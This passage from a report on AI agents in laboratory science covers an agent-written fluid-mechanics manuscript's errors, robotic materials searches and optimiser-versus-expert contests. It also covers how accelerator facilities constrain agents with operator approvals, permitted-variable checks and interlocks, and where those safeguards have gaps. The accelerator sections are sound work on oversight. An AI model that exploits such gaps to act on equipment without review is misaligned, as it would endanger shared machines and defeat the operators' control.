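The reported suppression values fall much more slowly than the law predicts, with a power of about −0.24 between the two endpoints. The law doesn't fit the remaining vibration either, which rises with a power of about 0.69. In any case, three points are too few to establish a law.

The width of the useful frequency band is also doubtful. The agent's manuscript gives it as about 0.14 Hz and presents this as enough tolerance for practical use. But 0.14 Hz is also the width of the fine scan, which ran from 0.70 to 0.84 Hz. The next higher frequency reported at the main spacing is 1.2 Hz, so the tests don't show the band's upper limit.

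Other apparent errors are less serious once the definitions are checked. For a single cylinder, the largest vibration was 0.79 diameters, compared with 1.0 to 1.2 in a well-known earlier experiment. Feng and colleagues score this as 87 per cent agreement, although 0.79 is 79 per cent of 1.0 and 66 per cent of 1.2. However, the manuscript defines amplitude as a root mean square, a kind of average over the whole cycle. For a smooth back-and-forth motion, a root mean square of 0.79 means a peak of about 1.12. If the earlier experiment measured peaks, the agreement is very good.

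That definition also implies vibrations beyond the sensor's stated range of 50 millimetres. The largest vibration in the study, behind a fixed cylinder, was 1.27 diameters, or 38 millimetres. If this is a root mean square, the peaks would reach about 54 millimetres. So either the definition is wrong or the sensor may have missed the largest swings. An engineer could find out by plotting one raw recording. Either way, the score of 87 per cent has no visible basis, but the suppression figures are more reliable because they divide one amplitude by another measured in the same way.

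The finding at a Reynolds number of 9,500 also survives in part. The Reynolds number is the water speed times the cylinder's diameter, divided by the water's viscosity, and engineers use it to compare flows of different sizes. The main text gives the tunnel's range as 540 to 7,500, which would put the finding out of reach. But the stated top speed of 0.35 metres a second gives

0.35 × 0.03 / 0.000001 = 10,500

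The manuscript's tables give 10,500 too, so the error is in the stated range. The manuscript reports that, at a spacing of 5, vibration peaks and then drops by 21 per cent. The speeds imply Reynolds numbers of about 9,600 at the peak and 10,200 after the drop, so 9,500 fits the peak better than the drop. The drop comes right at the end of the tunnel's range, and repeating the tests on either side of it would be an easy way to check that it is real.

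The paper also gives two sizes for the tunnel's test section, 0.3 metres wide and 0.3 metres deep in the main text, and 0.5 metres wide and 0.4 metres deep in the manuscript. A cylinder would block 10 per cent of the smaller section but 4.5 per cent of the larger one. Vinuesa, Brunton and McKeon (2023), in *The transformative potential of machine learning for experiments in fluid mechanics*, warn that blockage can change the flow. They also call error bars critical for interpreting an experiment, but the three suppression figures have none.

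Some of the explanations go beyond what the tunnel could measure. The agent attributed the suppression partly to changes in how vortices form, but the tunnel had no camera to record the flow. The force readings were "anomalously small", possibly because of a calibration fault that the manuscript leaves unresolved.

A formula combining the agent's proposed laws explained only 41 to 44 per cent of the variation in the results. The agent then found another formula, built like a small neural network, that explained 80 per cent. This second formula has 16 adjustable numbers, fitted to 148 tests, and Feng and colleagues report no separate tests to check it against. Olivucci and Rival, by comparison, kept back 207 of their 1,031 wind gusts to test their model.

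The basic result is still credible. Moving the front cylinder at about 0.82 Hz strongly reduced the vibration of the rear one in this tunnel, and neighbouring tests support this. The errors are mostly in the precision and the general laws. They appeared in the mode where experts gave feedback on every step, including the manuscript, so approval at each step did not ensure that anyone redid the arithmetic. Software could do much of this checking by routinely recalculating every ratio, total and range from the raw data, leaving the experts more time for harder questions, such as whether a baseline is the right one.

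### Thousands of trials a day

Fan's group has since built a much faster facility. *Embracing Flow Unsteadiness* (Han, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes eight parallel water channels that together run 18,000 trials a day. At that rate, they could match the MIT tank's first-year total in less than six days. The software learns by trial and error how to move artificial fins, flippers and webbed feet, and it doesn't use language-model agents.

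People control what the software learns by setting the goal and choosing the training method. Normally the software first learns to imitate a library of workable movements. When the researchers removed this stage as a test, the software learned to hold the flipper still in a low-drag position and never learned to swim.

Han and colleagues also provide two kinds of evidence that the tunnel study lacked. They repeated the training to see how much the outcome varied, and they recorded the flow around the moving flipper. The recordings show vortices forming as the thrust peaks, so the researchers could check their explanation against the observed flow.

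### The Boston robot

The robot at Boston University searched for structures that absorb energy well when crushed, as packaging and car crumple zones do. This crushing is hard to simulate because the structures' walls buckle, fold and press against one another.

Gongora, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced the compression-test robot in *A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design*. Five 3D printers make test structures, and a robot arm carries each one to a scale and then to a machine that crushes it. The study used small barrels of twisted columns. The goal was to achieve high toughness, the energy a barrel absorbs before it fails, without exceeding a limit on the force.

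The team first tested 600 designs on an evenly spaced grid, three times each. It then ran six campaigns of 100 tests each, with a Bayesian optimiser choosing the designs. To compare the results, the researchers made ten copies of the best design from each campaign and from the grid. The best designs from five of the six campaigns beat the best from the grid. In a further campaign with the printers working in parallel, the optimiser matched the grid in 32 tests, which is the basis for the claim of an almost 60-fold reduction in the number of tests. Because the comparison is with a grid, it does not show how an experienced engineer would have done.

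A later campaign was far larger. Snapp, Verdier and colleagues (2024), in *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership*, had the robot vary 11 dimensions of a hollow tube, including its height, thickness and twist, and use seven plastics. This gives trillions of possible designs. The goal was energy-absorbing efficiency, which compares a structure with an ideal one that pushes back at exactly the highest safe stress until it is completely flat:

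efficiency = energy absorbed before the stress exceeds the limit / (stress limit × original height × area)

A structure would score 75 per cent if it held exactly the limit until it was compressed to a quarter of its original height and then became too stiff. A plain printed tube scored 39.8 per cent. The best earlier result the researchers found was 71.8 per cent, for balsa wood.

The robot usually ran about 50 experiments a day, and 13,250 of its 25,387 experiments gave valid data. The best single result was 75.2 per cent, but further copies of that design averaged 73.1. The highest of 13,250 results is usually due partly to luck, so the researchers were right to make more copies. Another design averaged 73.3 per cent over 15 copies and is the better candidate for the record. Its average is still 1.5 points above balsa's figure, compared with 3.4 points for the best single result.

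### What people changed during the campaign

Snapp and colleagues describe three interventions that came before large improvements.

| Experiment | What people noticed | What they changed | Best efficiency, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,829 | Structures scored badly at the chosen stress limit for several different reasons | Recorded each structure's best efficiency and the stress limit at which it occurred | 45% to 55% |
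| 15,678 | Many parts in the stiffer plastics had the right mass but the wrong height | Let the printer cool before the robot removed them | 60% to 68% |
| 17,730 | The model predicted too little for the best structures | Used a model based only on results close to the best one | 70.6% to 75.2% |

The second change is the clearest example of human diagnosis. The robot was already rejecting parts whose mass or height was more than 5 per cent off target. The software applied this rule correctly, but it could not work out that the arm was squashing warm plastic. People saw the pattern in the rejections and connected it with how the printer released the parts. A program could at least have alerted them whenever one kind of rejection became unusually common.

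The robot kept searching throughout, so some of the later gains might have come without the changes. To measure an intervention's effect, the team would have had to continue an unchanged campaign alongside the new one. Snapp and colleagues say that fixed rules for intervening would have made the comparison cleaner but kept people from responding creatively to unexpected problems. Working without such rules was sensible for a team that mainly wanted better structures.

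The three interventions were only part of the human work. *Autonomous Discovery of Tough Structures* (Snapp, Verdier and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, lists 23 automatic ways of choosing experiments that people introduced one after another. People also selected 730 (about 6 per cent) of the valid experiments by hand. They added new plastics, allowed new kinds of twist and changed how the software sampled the possible designs. At one point they told the software to concentrate on low-density structures after seeing that these did best.

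Their daily supervision was mostly on the loop. The software marked designs that it couldn't print, and people confirmed those labels later. They also reviewed severe printing defects every day and excluded the affected parts. If a printer was still dirty after ten attempts to scrape it clean, the robot stopped using it and called an operator. Because the robot didn't wait for the daily review, a bad result could influence around 50 further choices before anyone removed it. This risk is tolerable when a wrong choice wastes a few grams of plastic.

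### When a test has to certify a design

An exploratory test helps a researcher decide what to try next, and a poor result does little harm. A certification test supports a promise that a product meets a requirement, and whoever signs it may also have legal duties. Several practices that worked well in Boston would be a problem in certification testing.

The robot looked for the best structure, but certification depends on the worst one a customer might receive. Gongora and colleagues printed one barrel design 240 times and found that its toughness had a standard deviation of 12.8 per cent of the mean. The record tube was much more consistent, with an average efficiency of 73.3 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. But if a buyer required an efficiency of at least 71.8 per cent and the results followed a bell curve, about one copy in 20 would fail, and a batch of 15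 would contain no failures about half the time.

To be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of copies pass, a laboratory needs 59 passes in a row, because

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

A design that passes only 95 per cent of the time would get through all 59 tests less than 5 per cent of the time. A robot that tests 50 parts a day could run all 59 tests in little more than a day. Automation could therefore be very useful for certification, provided the 59 copies are made after the team has settled on the design, because the results that led the team to choose it are likely to overstate how well it performs.

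Before it starts, the laboratory would also have to set the pass mark, the number of copies and the reasons for excluding a part. In Boston, people could drop a badly printed part because they were studying its shape. If the same printer will make the product, that part may be a failure the test should count. Changing the goal or the procedure halfway through would require a documented amendment, as with the injection limit in Toronto, and probably a new set of tests.

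The tests must also resemble the product's use. The Boston machine crushed its tubes at 2 millimetres a minute, but a helmet has to absorb a blow in a fraction of a second. In other work, Snapp and colleagues have used slow tests to predict impact performance. This is a good way to choose candidates, but a helmet maker would still need impact tests. They also point out that printing leaves small ridges in the walls, which may contribute to the efficiency. A moulded copy without the ridges would need its own tests.

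The Westlake manuscript moves too quickly from exploration to engineering advice. It presents design guidelines for underwater pipes, bridge cables and chimneys, while acknowledging that flows at sea usually have much higher Reynolds numbers. It recommends spacings of 3.0 to 3.5 diameters, although the control tests went no closer than 3.5. A wrong setting could also make the vibration worse. At one speed, moving the front cylinder by 20 millimetres at 1.2 Hz increased the rear cylinder's vibration by 31 per cent, whereas moving it by 30 millimetres reduced the vibration by 23 per cent. Before installing such a system, an engineer would need to know what happens if the motor drifts or stops.

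The same optimiser that looks for the least vibration could help find these dangerous conditions by looking for the most, and people could then include the worst cases in the fixed test plan. But tests picked by an optimiser can't show how often a design will fail in use, because the optimiser is designed to keep testing conditions that are useful to its search. The laboratory needs a random sample of realistic conditions to estimate how often failures will occur.

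Olivucci and Rival built a rig in which an array of 81 fans blew random gusts at a model wing. No software used the results to choose the next gust. From more than 1,000 gusts, they then picked ten that represented the rest. A model trained on those ten predicted the wing's lift with an average error within 20 per cent of the error when trained on about 500 gusts.

A reviewer could examine ten gusts closely, but not a thousand. Certification, though, requires more than good average performance. When the researchers trained models on single gusts, most of the models did badly on one particular gust, which an engineer certifying a wing would want to examine first. The researchers' random gusts also covered the chosen range evenly, whereas a certification test would need to reflect how often each kind of gust occurs in flight.

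## Particle accelerators and X-ray beamlines: agents on shared machines

A wrong choice by the Boston robot wasted a few grams of plastic, but a wrong setting at a synchrotron light source can stop dozens of experiments at once, because they all depend on the same electrons. The synchrotron keeps these electrons circling in a ring at close to the speed of light. Magnets bend their path, which makes them give off intense X-rays. The X-rays travel down separate channels, called beamlines, to stations where scientists examine samples.

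At the Advanced Light Source (ALS) in Berkeley, California, more than 40 beamlines share one ring. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) reports that any interruption of the beam loses at least 30 minutes and possibly several hours. With 40 beamlines in use, a 30-minute loss adds up to 20 hours of beamline time. An incorrect magnet setting can also damage hardware. Facilities like the ALS therefore divide authority according to how many people a mistake would affect.

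### Operators, beamline scientists and visiting users

Control-room operators look after the beam. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) describes their job at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago. Operators there respond first to alarms, tune the beam and correct it to keep losses low, while a crew chief supervises the shift. Beamline scientists are staff who run the equipment at one beamline. Visiting users bring samples and questions and get a limited period on the instrument, called beam time.

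| Person | What they may decide | Who a mistake usually affects |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Beam settings, response to alarms, an agent's changes to the accelerator | Every beamline |
| Beamline scientist | Equipment, procedures and software at one beamline | That beamline |
| Visiting user | Sample, scientific goal and measurements during the beam time | That experiment |

Control software can enforce these divisions. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system under test at an ALS beamline, with separate logins for staff, scientists and guests. Its built-in agent has the rights of whoever is logged in. The user must approve any outside program that tries to connect, and the system rejects the request if nobody answers within a short time. But an approved program keeps its access for the rest of the session, so one approval may cover many later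 actions.

In January 2026, 100 people from ten facilities met in Berkeley to discuss AI agents on shared machines. Their report, *Agentic AI for User Facilities* (Hellert, Abramov and colleagues, 2026), recommends giving an agent only some of its user's rights, and only during that user's beam time. By default, the agent should only read data, and a person should approve any change. The participants also worried about visiting users with little training who work outside normal hours. Approval by such a user is a weak safeguard, so the limits built into the equipment matter more during those hours.

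### One request at the Advanced Light Source

The ALS agent, called the Accelerator Assistant, takes requests in plain language. Hellert and colleagues demonstrated it on insertion devices, which are rows of magnets that make the electrons wiggle and emit X-rays. Changing the gap between the rows changes the X-rays but can also affect the electron beam that everyone shares. The user wanted to check for hysteresis, in which the beam's height would depend on whether a gap was opening or closing.

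The user asked the agent to find the largest and smallest gap of each device over the previous three days, then write a script to move each device between those limits and back, stopping at 30 points. At each point, the script should wait five seconds and then measure the beam five times in a second. It should plot the results at the end. These limits were sensible because they kept the scan within gaps that the machine had recently used.

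A small language model first converted "the last three days" into dates. The agent then searched for the right variables in an organised list of about 10,000 important ones. The control system exposes more than 230,000 in total, each a reading or setting such as a magnet's current. A mistake in this search could be serious, because an otherwise correct script would move the wrong device if it had the wrong variable name.

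The agent wrote a complete plan before using any of its tools. *Osprey*, the framework it runs on, has an optional review mode that lets a user approve, edit or reject individual steps (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025). The ALS separately requires an operator's approval before the agent changes anything on the accelerator.

After retrieving the old gap values and calculating the limits, the agent described what the scan script should do, specified the form of the results, and then wrote the code. The script ran only after the operator approved it. It ran in an isolated software environment, moved the devices and recorded the beam size. Another script drew the plots.

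The operator approves a script here, which may contain hundreds of movements. If the scan stopped at 30 points in each direction, one device would take about

2 × 30 × (5 + 1) seconds = 6 minutes

without counting the time the magnets spend moving. At that pace, an hour's scan would cover at most ten devices and 600 settings. The arrangement resembles the approval of a whole campaign in Toronto, except that the reviewer has to understand code.

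The plots showed no significant hysteresis, as the physicists expected. Because the result was expected, the experiment was a good first trial, like the known reaction in Toronto, but a weaker test of whether the agent could interpret a surprising result.

### How much time the agent saved

According to Hellert and colleagues, preparing the measurement by hand would typically take several hours, while the agent needed a few minutes. They describe this as a saving of two orders of magnitude. The scan itself still took about an hour. If an expert needed five hours to prepare and the agent needed three minutes, the whole job would be about six times as fast with the agent, taking 63 minutes instead of six hours.

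The hundredfold speedup also depends on an estimate of how long an expert would take, since nobody timed one doing the same job. In one passage, Hellert and colleagues put the manual work at "a couple of hours", which would make the agent about 40 times as fast. Either speedup would be very useful to a physicist who needs an unusual measurement once and has no ready-made script. People still chose the question, approved the changes to the machine and judged whether the result made physical sense.

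### What changed in the production version

Hellert, Martino and colleagues report in *Status of Osprey* that by May 2026 they had replaced much of the agent's software. They retired their own planning program in favor of a general coding agent, currently Anthropic's Claude Code. A facility can use a different agent and keep the same operator screens, safety checks and connections to the machine.

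The new version checks each proposed change in a fixed order:

1. Software scans the agent's code for risky patterns.
2. An operator approves, modifies or rejects the action.
3. Software checks that the action uses only permitted variables and stays within the limits for each one.
4. The approved command runs in an isolated environment with restricted access to the control network.

The third check protects the machine if a tired operator approves a value outside the permitted limits. It doesn't catch a permitted value that is wrong at that moment, for example because a beamline is in the middle of a delicate measurement. Running this check before the review as well would save operators from reading requests that the software will reject.

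The ALS also runs several copies of the system with different access rights, so one group of users can have an agent that only reads data while another has one that can propose changes. Seven US accelerator facilities have deployed the framework. At the Linac Coherent Light Source, an X-ray laser in California, the agent used records of earlier runs to choose an optimiser's variables, ranges and goals. Operators can take 15 minutes to configure an optimiser by hand. Hellert and colleagues say the resulting run substantially improved the laser's intensity, but they give no figure.

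Being able to replace the agent is convenient, but a new model may make different mistakes within the same limits, so a facility should repeat its tests after each change. Hellert (2026) notes that opportunities for development on working machines are limited and the operational risk is high. The January workshop recommended simulations for this purpose. The ALS hysteresis request would make a good standard test because the right variables and expected result are known.

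Tennant (2026) goes much further in *Toward a Fully Autonomous, AI-Native Particle Accelerator*, proposing that future accelerators be designed from the start to run with minimal human intervention. Tennant also took part in the January workshop, which favoured human approval for present machines. The two positions are compatible if new accelerators have better sensors and automatic protection, but results from the ALS can't show that such a design would work.

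### What agents may do at the Advanced Photon Source

The Advanced Photon Source (APS), at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, uses agents both at its beamlines and on the accelerator. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, September 2026) describes their use. The accelerator has a single control system with a few million variables and no natural way to confine an agent to one part of it, so the facility restricts what the agent may change.

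| Accelerator task | What the agent did | Access it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable beam monitors | Counted two years of failures and identified the worst units for repair | Reading archived data |
| New system for steadying the beam | Compared the beam's motion before and after staff switched it on in two sections | Reading measurements |
| Unwanted motion at 60 Hz | Set up and triggered a fast recording, then searched for the source | Starting a measurement |
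| Quality of the electron beam | Ran an existing measurement routine, including a magnet scan | Changing permitted settings |

The third task shows that "read-only" needs a careful definition. To get data on the 60 Hz motion, the agent had to configure and trigger a recording, which probably carries little risk but is still an action on the equipment. The agent found a pattern across one family of magnets. It also found a single power supply that was much worse than its neighbours. Staff have scheduled that power supply for inspection, so a person will check the diagnosis before any repair.

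The last task is the only one in which the agent changed magnet settings. It selected the configuration and started a routine that experts had already tested, but did not write the scan itself. The agent therefore had less freedom than the ALS agent had in the hysteresis experiment. This also makes review easier, because the operator only has to check the settings and whether it is a good time to run the routine.

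Agents have more freedom to act at the beamlines. A user of an X-ray microscope asked an agent for a fine scan around the centre of a boundary visible in earlier images. The agent fitted a line to the boundary, calculated the centre and started one scan there. At other beamlines, staff are developing an assistant that may look up equipment and draft commands, which the user reviews before they run.

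Du and colleagues describe no accidents or damaged equipment. They report that the accelerator system has no way to settle conflicts between two agents that try to use the same equipment, though they say this has not mattered in practice because so few agents are allowed to change anything. The central catalogue of approved tools, which their plans depend on, does not yet exist. They also give no count of wrong diagnoses or refused commands, so their account shows which tasks the APS considers suitable for agents but not how reliably the agents perform them.

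### An interlock and its limits

BAIT MCP, a program that connects agents to beamline equipment, passes their requests to a queue that can run only one operation on the equipment at a time. Reading a value happens in the background, so an agent can check a motor's position during a scan. But if the agent tries to move the motor during a scan, the queue rejects the command, regardless of why the agent sent it.

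This is an interlock, but it covers only commands that go through the queue. It doesn't stop an operator from moving the motor by hand or a second program from contacting the motor directly. BAIT MCP also has no approval step of its own. It relies on the agent's software to ask a person first, so if a facility connects an agent that doesn't, the equipment will move without review.

Du and colleagues recommend treating the agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". Limits on position, speed and exposure should be in the equipment or its control system, where an agent can't bypass them. A lock shared by all programs should record which program controls an instrument, expire if that program crashes, and let an operator take over at once. They also suggest a gateway that lets agents read selected variables and change only those a task requires.

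If an agent sends a command and gets no reply, the equipment may already be carrying it out. Sending the command again could move a motor twice or repeat an exposure that damages the sample, so the software should first check what the equipment did. It should also check that the equipment has stopped after a cancel request, because the request may not have worked.

### X-ray experiments with a complete record of who decided what

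*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) records how one scientist and a team of agents worked together at the National Synchrotron Light Source II in New York State, over three sessions totalling more than 50 active hours. The main sample was a film of tiny semiconductor rods, some lying flat and others standing upright. The team wanted to map how the rods packed together, which affects the light the film can emit.

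A lead agent took the scientist's instructions and divided the work among four others. One operated the beamline, one analysed the X-ray patterns, one set up the optimiser and one produced live plots. Established scientific programs did the calculations, and a Gaussian-process optimiser chose where on the film to measure next. The scientist repeatedly changed the goal mid-session. At one point the team switched from expected improvement to the upper confidence bound to focus the optimiser on the strongest signals.

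The team saved every message between the scientist and the agents, and among the agents. It also saved edits to program files, with the old text, the new text and the time. Afterwards, an auditing system based on Claude Opus 5.5 identified each idea, decision, finding and correction, and traced how they were connected.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,362 | 1,881 | 1,551 |
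| Messages from the scientist | 253 | 299 | 268 |
| Decisions | 467 | 696 | 470 |
| Decisions by the scientist | 178 | 216 | 163 |
| Errors corrected | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Errors the scientist noticed first | 17 | 14 | 26 |

The scientist made about a third of the decisions and was the first to notice 57 of the 392 errors (15 per cent). Agents caught most of the rest by checking code, files and one another's statements. They also caught some of the scientist's mistakes, including a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten.

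The scientist noticed several errors that the agents had missed despite checking. In the third session, the scientist asked for steps as small as 0.01 millimetres between measurements, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. But the scientist saw on the live plot that the measurements still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres. The agent in charge of the optimiser then found and corrected the fault in the code. The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted towards upright rods, although the aim was to study flat ones.

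These counts leave out errors that nobody noticed. An agent that makes many mistakes and corrects them all would look worse in such an audit than one whose mistakes go undetected. Planting a few harmless faults, like the false proposals that could test reviewers in Toronto, would help show how many errors go unnoticed.

### What outsiders can check in the record

The record lets a reader follow a decision from the first suggestion to the result. For example, in the second session the scientist noticed an extra peak in one X-ray pattern, and the lead agent asked for a comparison with neighbouring patterns. The analysing agent's first program missed the peak. After inspecting the plot, the agent wrote another program that located the peak accurately, and the team used the peak to steer later measurements. An ordinary laboratory log might have kept only the final program and the new measurements.

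The researchers also tested the audit by having two OpenAI models check all 392 accounts of who had introduced, noticed and fixed an error. One model upheld 84 per cent and the other 79 per cent. A human rater upheld 18 of 21 such accounts, but only 8 of 13 accounts of how a decision came about. The two human raters have the same initials as two of the researchers, so they were probably not outsiders. The individual accounts are too uncertain to be used for assigning blame, but the overall finding that most corrections involved several participants held up.

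Outsiders can download the agents' instructions, the rules for the audit, some X-ray images from the second session and an edited extract of that session's record. The full record is available on request, subject to the facility's security policy. An independent group can examine the method but would need the researchers' help to recount the errors or reanalyse all the X-ray data. A record of decisions is most useful when the measurements are public too, as A-Lab's diffraction patterns were.

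### Reviewing decisions while the beam is on

The three sessions contain 1,633 decisions, or roughly one every two minutes, and the agents made 1,076 of them. Reviewing each of the agents' decisions for one minute would have taken the scientist about 18 hours. This estimate excludes the positions that the optimiser chose on the film, which passed between programs without any discussion. The scientist approved the main changes and watched the plots, so most of the supervision was on the loop.

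Luthra and colleagues found that the agent operating the beamline asked for permission too often, even to change a sample's name slightly. They recommend accepting low-risk decisions automatically and keeping human approval for safety-critical actions and matters of judgement.

The timings give a rough idea of how much time approval adds. The scientist asked for 23 changes to the running experiment, such as a new goal or search region. The first measurement with the change in place came a median of 22 minutes after the request and 12 minutes after the final approval. In the third session, which had the most complicated changes, the medians were 53 and 14 minutes, so most of the wait came before approval.

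That time includes discussion and programming, so only part of it was spent waiting for a person. The old version of the experiment may also have kept collecting useful data. To measure the time lost to approval alone, the team would need to know when each change was ready, when the scientist approved it and whether the beam was in use in between. The saved messages contain much of this information, and a follow-up could probably calculate the loss without new beam time.

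Too little review can also waste beam time. *A modular framework for collaborative human-AI, multi-modal and multi-beamline synchrotron experiments* (2025) describes agents that took many measurements near the edge of a sample and too few elsewhere. The researchers discovered the problem during their allotted time. They had also allowed one agent only to suggest measurements, not to add them to the queue. In such an experiment, briefly checking the map after the first few dozen measurements would be more useful than approving each position.

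On the accelerator, how much beamline time is lost while an operator reviews a script depends on whether the beam is running. The beamlines can keep working while the operator reads a script for a planned study. After a fault has stopped the beam, the ALS can lose a combined 40 minutes of beamline time for each minute of reading. Operators are then under the most pressure to approve a quick repair, and a second mistake could prolong the interruption.

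An agent that only reads data can help in this situation. At Fermilab, the agent compared an explanation from an old logbook entry with live readings and found within minutes that the explanation did not match the machine's actual configuration. Accelerator experts confirmed the mismatch, so the operators could discard the explanation without giving the agent any power to change the machine.

For planned experiments, people can do much of the review before the beam time starts by testing the software on old data and agreeing on limits. They can also use some of the time that agents save for checking. Luthra and colleagues say that setting up a basic autonomous experiment at their beamline used to take about six hours, and that the three sessions took 100 to 133 minutes. A scientist who spent another hour examining the set-up would still start measuring almost three hours earlier.

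## Does software choose experiments better than experts, or better with them?

At the New York beamline, a scientist and a team of agents shared the decisions. Nobody ran the same sessions with the agents alone or the scientist alone, so we don't know whether working together helped. Researchers have made that comparison elsewhere, mostly in chemistry. It raises three questions that people often confuse: whether software or an expert picks the better next experiment, whether a person improves on what the software would do alone, and what happens to the expert's job. The answers can differ, since a program could pick temperatures better than any chemist and still leave chemists with more to do.

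### Contests between experts and optimisers

Ross King's group ran one of the earliest contests between software and people at choosing experiments. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) describes a robot that studied yeast strains, each lacking one gene. A strain that cannot make an amino acid grows only if the robot supplies what is missing, so the pattern of growth shows which step in making the amino acid the lost gene controls. A good experiment rules out many explanations at once. Starting from 16 possible explanations, four tests that each halve the list leave only one.

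The robot's strategy cost a third as much as always picking the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as picking at random. It was only "competitive" with people, but that result is more informative because random choice is easy to beat. It shows that more than 20 years ago, software could match people at choosing experiments in a small, well-mapped part of biology.

Shields, Stevens and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger contest, described in *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*. They measured the yield of one palladium-catalysed reaction under 1,728 combinations of base, solvent, temperature, concentration and ligand, a molecule that attaches to the metal and changes how it behaves. They then turned the measurements into an online game. Players picked five experiments, saw the real yields and picked five more, for up to 20 rounds. Fifty people played,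 including chemists and engineers at the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb and students and professors at American universities. A Bayesian optimiser also chose five experiments at a time, in 50 runs with random starting points.

The human players' first five experiments beat the optimiser's, which were chosen at random, but after the fifth round the optimiser was ahead on average. All of its runs found the best yield, while 28 of the 50 players came within 1 per cent of it. The three best recipes shared an unusual ligand, and Shields and colleagues suggest that experts may favour ligands they know from similar reactions.

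Part of the optimiser's advantage came from running more rounds. Most players stopped before the twentieth, some because they thought they had found the best conditions. If everyone who stopped early had reached a perfect yield in the next round, the average player would have done about as well as the optimiser. Shields and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but it shows how much the result depends on when people stop. A chemist who has a good yield and other work to do may be right to stop.

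The rules also favoured the software. Players could not look anything up, whereas a chemist normally reads about similar reactions first. The researchers had tuned the optimiser on six other reactions, and people had drawn up the list of 1,728 combinations. The contest is good evidence that an optimiser searches such a list more reliably than a chemist working from memory, but it didn't test whether software or chemists would draw up a better list.

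A smaller set of trials had a closer result. *Adaptive Optimization of Chemical Reactions with Minimal Experimental Information* describes *LabMate.ML*, a program that starts from a random sample of 0.03 to 0.04 per cent of the possible conditions. In double-blind competitions it was competitive with human experts but did not beat them, which is still impressive for so little data.

### The contest that the teams won

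Duros, Grizou and colleagues (2019) at the University of Glasgow tested people and software separately and together in *Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition*. They wanted to map which mixtures would produce crystals of a large cluster containing molybdenum and cerium, so they scored each method by how accurately a model trained on its data predicted which other mixtures would form crystals.

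In each round of the team runs, the algorithm proposed 20 experiments and a chemist picked ten. A robot mixed the chemicals for those ten, and the results went back to the algorithm. After ten rounds, each method had 100 experiments.

| Who chose the experiments | Runs | Accuracy of the resulting model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet (starting data only) | – | 66.5% |
| Chemists alone | 2 | 66.3% |
| Algorithm alone | 2 | 71.8% |
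| Chemist and algorithm together | 3 | 75.6% |

The chemists working alone each ran 100 experiments without improving the map. People had done better in the group's previous contest, which used another compound. Their data gave 77.1 per cent, compared with 82.4 for the algorithm and 68.1 for random choice. The algorithm beat the chemists both times, but a chemist still improved on the algorithm.

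This evidence is encouraging, but the experiment was very small. All three teams explored the mixtures more widely than either run of the algorithm, but if the two methods were equally good, that ordering would turn up by chance one time in ten. The human players appear to have been two of the paper's co-authors. The nine runs, including two random ones, produced 900 experiments in total, so they probably supplied most of the 989 experiments used to score the models. If so, the teams, with three runs, would have influenced the test more than any other group.

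I would most like to see another control in which the algorithm proposes 20 experiments and a simple rule picks the ten that differ most from one another. If the rule did as well as the chemists, the gain would come from spreading the experiments out, but if the chemists did better, their knowledge of the chemistry would be the likelier explanation. They knew, for instance, that too little acid keeps the reaction from starting properly and that too much of the reducing agent takes it too far.

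### What language models change

Optimisers like the one in the 2021 game start with no knowledge of chemistry, whereas language models are trained on a great deal of writing about it. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 language models with six versions of Bayesian optimisation on six sets of reactions whose results chemists had already measured. Each method ran 20 campaigns on each set.

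The best language models matched or beat the optimisers on the five sets with a single goal. Their advantage grew when good conditions were rare. The optimisers did better on the remaining set, where the goal was to make more of one product and less of another. MacKnight and colleagues recommend language models for choosing among many ingredients on a small budget, and optimisers for continuous settings such as temperature, for competing goals and for unfamiliar chemistry.

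These were fair baselines. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* argues that a language model should have to beat a strong purpose-built optimiser, since beating random search proves little. On one of the six sets, random search itself came close to a perfect result, so that set is almost useless for comparing methods.

A bigger worry is that the models may remember published results from their training. MacKnight and colleagues answer that the models also did well on a recent dataset that was unlikely to be in their training data. That helps, but testing them on a reaction first measured after their release would settle the question.

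The comparison did not include human participants. MacKnight and colleagues built a website where chemists can attempt the same reactions, and they note that direct comparisons with experts are still scarce. Repeating the 2021 game with current language models would take little work because the yields are already recorded. Researchers would need to check whether the models had memorised the answers, and let the chemists read the literature, since the models have in effect already read it.

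### Judging what to test when nobody supplies a list

Experts also design experiments rather than only picking them from a list, and *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) requires an agent to do the same. The agent receives a real laboratory's notes and data up to some point and requests new measurements within a budget. A second agent supplies the results from the laboratory's later records, or from calculations based on them. The first agent then writes a report, which a judging model compares with what the laboratory eventually found.

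Claude Fable 5.2 did best on the 52 tasks, averaging 45.0 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40.2, and the others scored between 5.4 and 31.7. A report that misses one essential point gets zero, however good the rest is.

Wan and Zhu classified 16 failed runs by Opus 5.5 and found that seven failed because the agent accepted an explanation without testing it against another. In one task, a test for sugar in oysters read about 30 per cent low. The agent checked the pipettes with water and concluded they were accurate, but it never checked the one-microlitre transfer, which delivered only about 70 per cent of the sample. Doubling the spending budget rescued only two failed runs.

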